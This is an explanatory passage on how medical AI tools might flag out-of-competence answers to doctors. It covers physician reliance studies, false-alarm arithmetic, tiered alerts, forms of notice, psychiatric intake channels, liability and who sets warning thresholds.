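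The format of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on 101 US radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. Because a list looks like the more cautious format, this result means a developer cannot assume that an answer that sounds less certain will make doctors more careful.

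Chanda's results show how strongly doctors respond to signs of support, whether or not the answer deserves it:

| Situation | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row has only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions in the two columns may also have differed in other ways. Still, doctors who saw no support rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two-thirds of the right advice. This pattern suggests that the third premise is plausible for notices that are usually right and doubtful for the rest.

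### The cost of false alarms

Doctors already make less use of good AI advice than they could. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If doctors ignore good advice even without warnings, frequent warnings could make them ignore more of it. Newer models are more capable than the one in that trial, so doctors who ignore their advice may lose even more.

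How much good advice a notice puts at risk depends on how rare the difficult cases are. Suppose doctors at a hospital send a model 1,000 queries, and 50 are out of competence. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would sort the queries like this:

| | Notice | No notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of competence | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Within competence | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

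Only 40 of the 135 notices, or 30%, correctly flag a difficult case. If each notice takes two minutes to deal with, doctors spend four and a half hours on them, or nearly seven minutes per correct flag. That may be worth the time for insulin infusions but not for referral letters.

Doctors who have dismissed many wrong or unimportant alerts are likely to give later ones only a glance. In a 2006 review of studies of drug safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. An override can be the right decision, since the doctor may already know about an interaction and have a good reason to accept it.

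#### Tiered alerts at Penda Health

Interrupting clinicians only for the most serious concerns can reduce this fatigue. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested such a design with OpenAI in 2025. Its tool, AI Consult, used a language model to review clinicians' decisions as they filled in the patient's record. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician could choose to open, and red for a serious one that the clinician had to view before continuing. In a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

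AI Consult looked for clinicians' mistakes and did not report the limits of its own competence. The study therefore does not show that a model can recognize its own limits, but it is good evidence that clinicians in busy clinics will act on alerts designed this way.

The same design could make the 135 notices less disruptive. Suppose the detector shows red alerts for its 25 strongest signals, and 20 of those are right. The other 110 notices are yellow, and 20 of those are right. Doctors have to stop only 25 times, for alerts that are right 80% of the time, and can open the yellow notices when they have doubts of their own. These figures are invented, and the design works only if the detector's strongest signals are also its most accurate.

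### How silence comes to read as approval

Of the 865 answers without a notice, only 10 (1.2%) are out of competence, compared with 5% of all queries. A doctor is right to find the absence of a notice somewhat reassuring. The risk is that after a few weeks the doctor takes it to mean the software has checked the answer and found it correct.

This can cancel out the benefit of the notices. Suppose the model's answer is wrong in all 50 out-of-competence cases, and that a doctor with no notices catches 60% of the wrong answers. The table shows what happens if notices change how carefully the doctor checks:

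| Doctor's checking | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|
| No notices; catches 60% | 20 |
| Catches 90% with a notice and 60% without | 8 |
| Catches 90% with a notice and 20% without | 12 |
| Catches 60% with a notice and 20% without | 24 |

In the third row, the doctor trusts unflagged answers too much, but the notices still help overall. In the last row, the doctor has also grown tired of false alarms and checks flagged answers no more carefully than before, so the hospital would have been better off without the detector.

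A green light makes the problem worse because it is an explicit sign of approval, which silence only implies. Software that checks for missing facts could instead show the doctor what it has checked, for example "kidney function and potassium present; dose not verified". The hospital could also tell its doctors what share of difficult cases the detector misses, which is one in five in this example. No trial appears to have measured whether either step keeps doctors checking for themselves.

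### Forms of notice

A notice can do more than display a warning. These are the main options for the 70-year-old with kidney failure, or for a similar patient:

| Form | Example | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The adviser declines to propose a rate for a newborn | A written exclusion that software can check | The doctor may ask a less restricted chatbot |
| Answer with a case-specific flag | It proposes a rate and warns that dosing errors were common in tests on patients with kidney failure | Moderate doubt about an answer the doctor can check | The doctor may read only the rate |
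| Request for missing data | It asks for the latest potassium and kidney results before proposing a rate | A required fact that is absent | It misses facts that nobody listed |
| Routing to a colleague | It sends the case to the diabetes team | Serious possible harm, with a specialist available | Delay, and more work for the specialist |
| Log entry for the deployer | It records the case for later review and shows the doctor nothing | Weak signals and unproven detectors | It does nothing for this patient |

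When the model is missing a fact, it is usually best for it to ask the doctor. The doctor can often find a potassium result, for example, in seconds, and the model can then give a better answer. A warning that some information may be missing leaves the doctor to work out what it is.

A flag should give the reason for doubt and what to check. "This answer may be inaccurate" does neither, so it is a disclaimer even if it appears only on selected answers. The flag should probably also come before the dose, because a doctor who sees the number first may anchor on it. The trials described above did not test whether the order matters.

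Refusing or routing a question withholds an answer, so it needs stronger evidence than a flag does. It is also risky in an emergency, when the doctor may need an answer at once. Any notice given in an emergency has to be short because the doctor has little time to review advice. The FDA raises this concern about time under its fourth decision-support criterion.

Logging a new detector's notices is a good way to start. During shadow deployment, the hospital can use the log to count false alarms before doctors see any notices. Once doctors start seeing them, the log can show which ones they always dismiss. But logging should not permanently replace telling the doctor about a danger the software has clearly identified.

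#### Separate channels in psychiatric intake

When a patient uses the software directly, its designers also have to decide who sees a notice. A message such as "possible psychosis; low confidence" could help a psychiatrist but frighten a patient. In the psychiatric intake study by Schmidgall and colleagues, the model interviewed the patient in a chat and submitted its ranked diagnoses, urgency rating and management plan through separate tools. It also wrote a summary for the patient and a clinical note. During training, it lost points if it revealed treatment instructions or internal clinical content while taking the patient's history.

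That penalty applies to the interview and does not permanently keep the diagnosis from the patient. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a tool that makes the separation more explicit, with one mode for clinicians and another for patients. Clinicians see the full list of possible diagnoses, with the evidence and a confidence indicator for each. Patients get structured feedback without diagnostic labels, and the software directs them to immediate human help if it detects signs of acute risk.

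It seems right for a model to report uncertainty about a diagnosis to the clinician, who can resolve it, but to warn both the clinician and the patient of immediate danger, since the clinician may not read the note for hours.

Schmidgall and colleagues also propose a safeguard against missed questions. A checklist outside the model would keep the interview from ending until the model had covered the mandatory safety topics. This is similar to a request for missing data, except that the software sends it to the model and the clinician need not see it.

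### Whether notices shift liability

A notice creates a record that the doctor was warned. If the 70-year-old's glucose then falls dangerously low, the patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor followed the advice anyway. The software company can argue that it warned a qualified professional of the risk. In many US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, but it is unclear whether courts would apply the same rule to a general-purpose chatbot.

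This gives companies a reason to warn too often. The 95 false alarms in the example do the company little harm, while any of the 10 missed cases could lead to a lawsuit. But each warning a doctor dismisses may later look like negligence, so doctors might defer every flagged case, including the 95 the model could have handled.

A specific warning can still be fair to the doctor. A doctor told to verify everything is already responsible for finding errors without knowing where to look, and a flag about kidney failure at least makes that task manageable. A notice that gives no reason and is wrong 70% of the time provides very little help, and the doctor is still responsible for finding the errors.

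Courts and hospitals should therefore consider the quality of a notice as well as its existence. A company that relies on a notice in its defense could reasonably have to disclose how often the notice is right and how many cases it misses. A notice also should not excuse a fault the company could have fixed. If testing shows that a model often recommends dangerous doses for patients with kidney failure, the company should correct or block those answers, in line with the European rule that warnings come last among risk controls. Once they apply, Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to do more than warn users. Groups representing care providers want developers to be responsible for how generative AI devices perform, and a notice that only shifts blame to the doctor would conflict with that aim.

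### Who should set the threshold

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more of the difficult cases but also produces more false alarms. The model's provider cannot choose the right balance for every hospital without knowing local conditions. Individual doctors are also poorly placed to choose, because a doctor tired of alerts at 3 a.m. may be tempted to turn them off.

The hospital is usually in the best position to set the threshold for warnings, because it knows its patients and staff and can see the results across many doctors. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) argues that health systems need credible ways to check AI intake tools against local clinical standards, both before patients use them and as models, prompts and standards change. The warning threshold needs the same kind of review after every model update.

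To choose a warning threshold, a hospital needs the detector's supplier to report the detector's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, including for groups such as patients with kidney failure. The supplier should also set a minimum level of warning for the most dangerous errors that hospitals cannot switch off. A small clinic without the staff to choose a threshold could start with the supplier's default and review a sample of warnings each month.

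A doctor who uses ChatGPT for Clinicians through an individual account may have no hospital to set the warning threshold, so the AI provider has to set it. The provider could ask the doctor a few questions at the start, such as whether the patient is in intensive care and whether a specialist is available, and adjust the threshold based on the answers.
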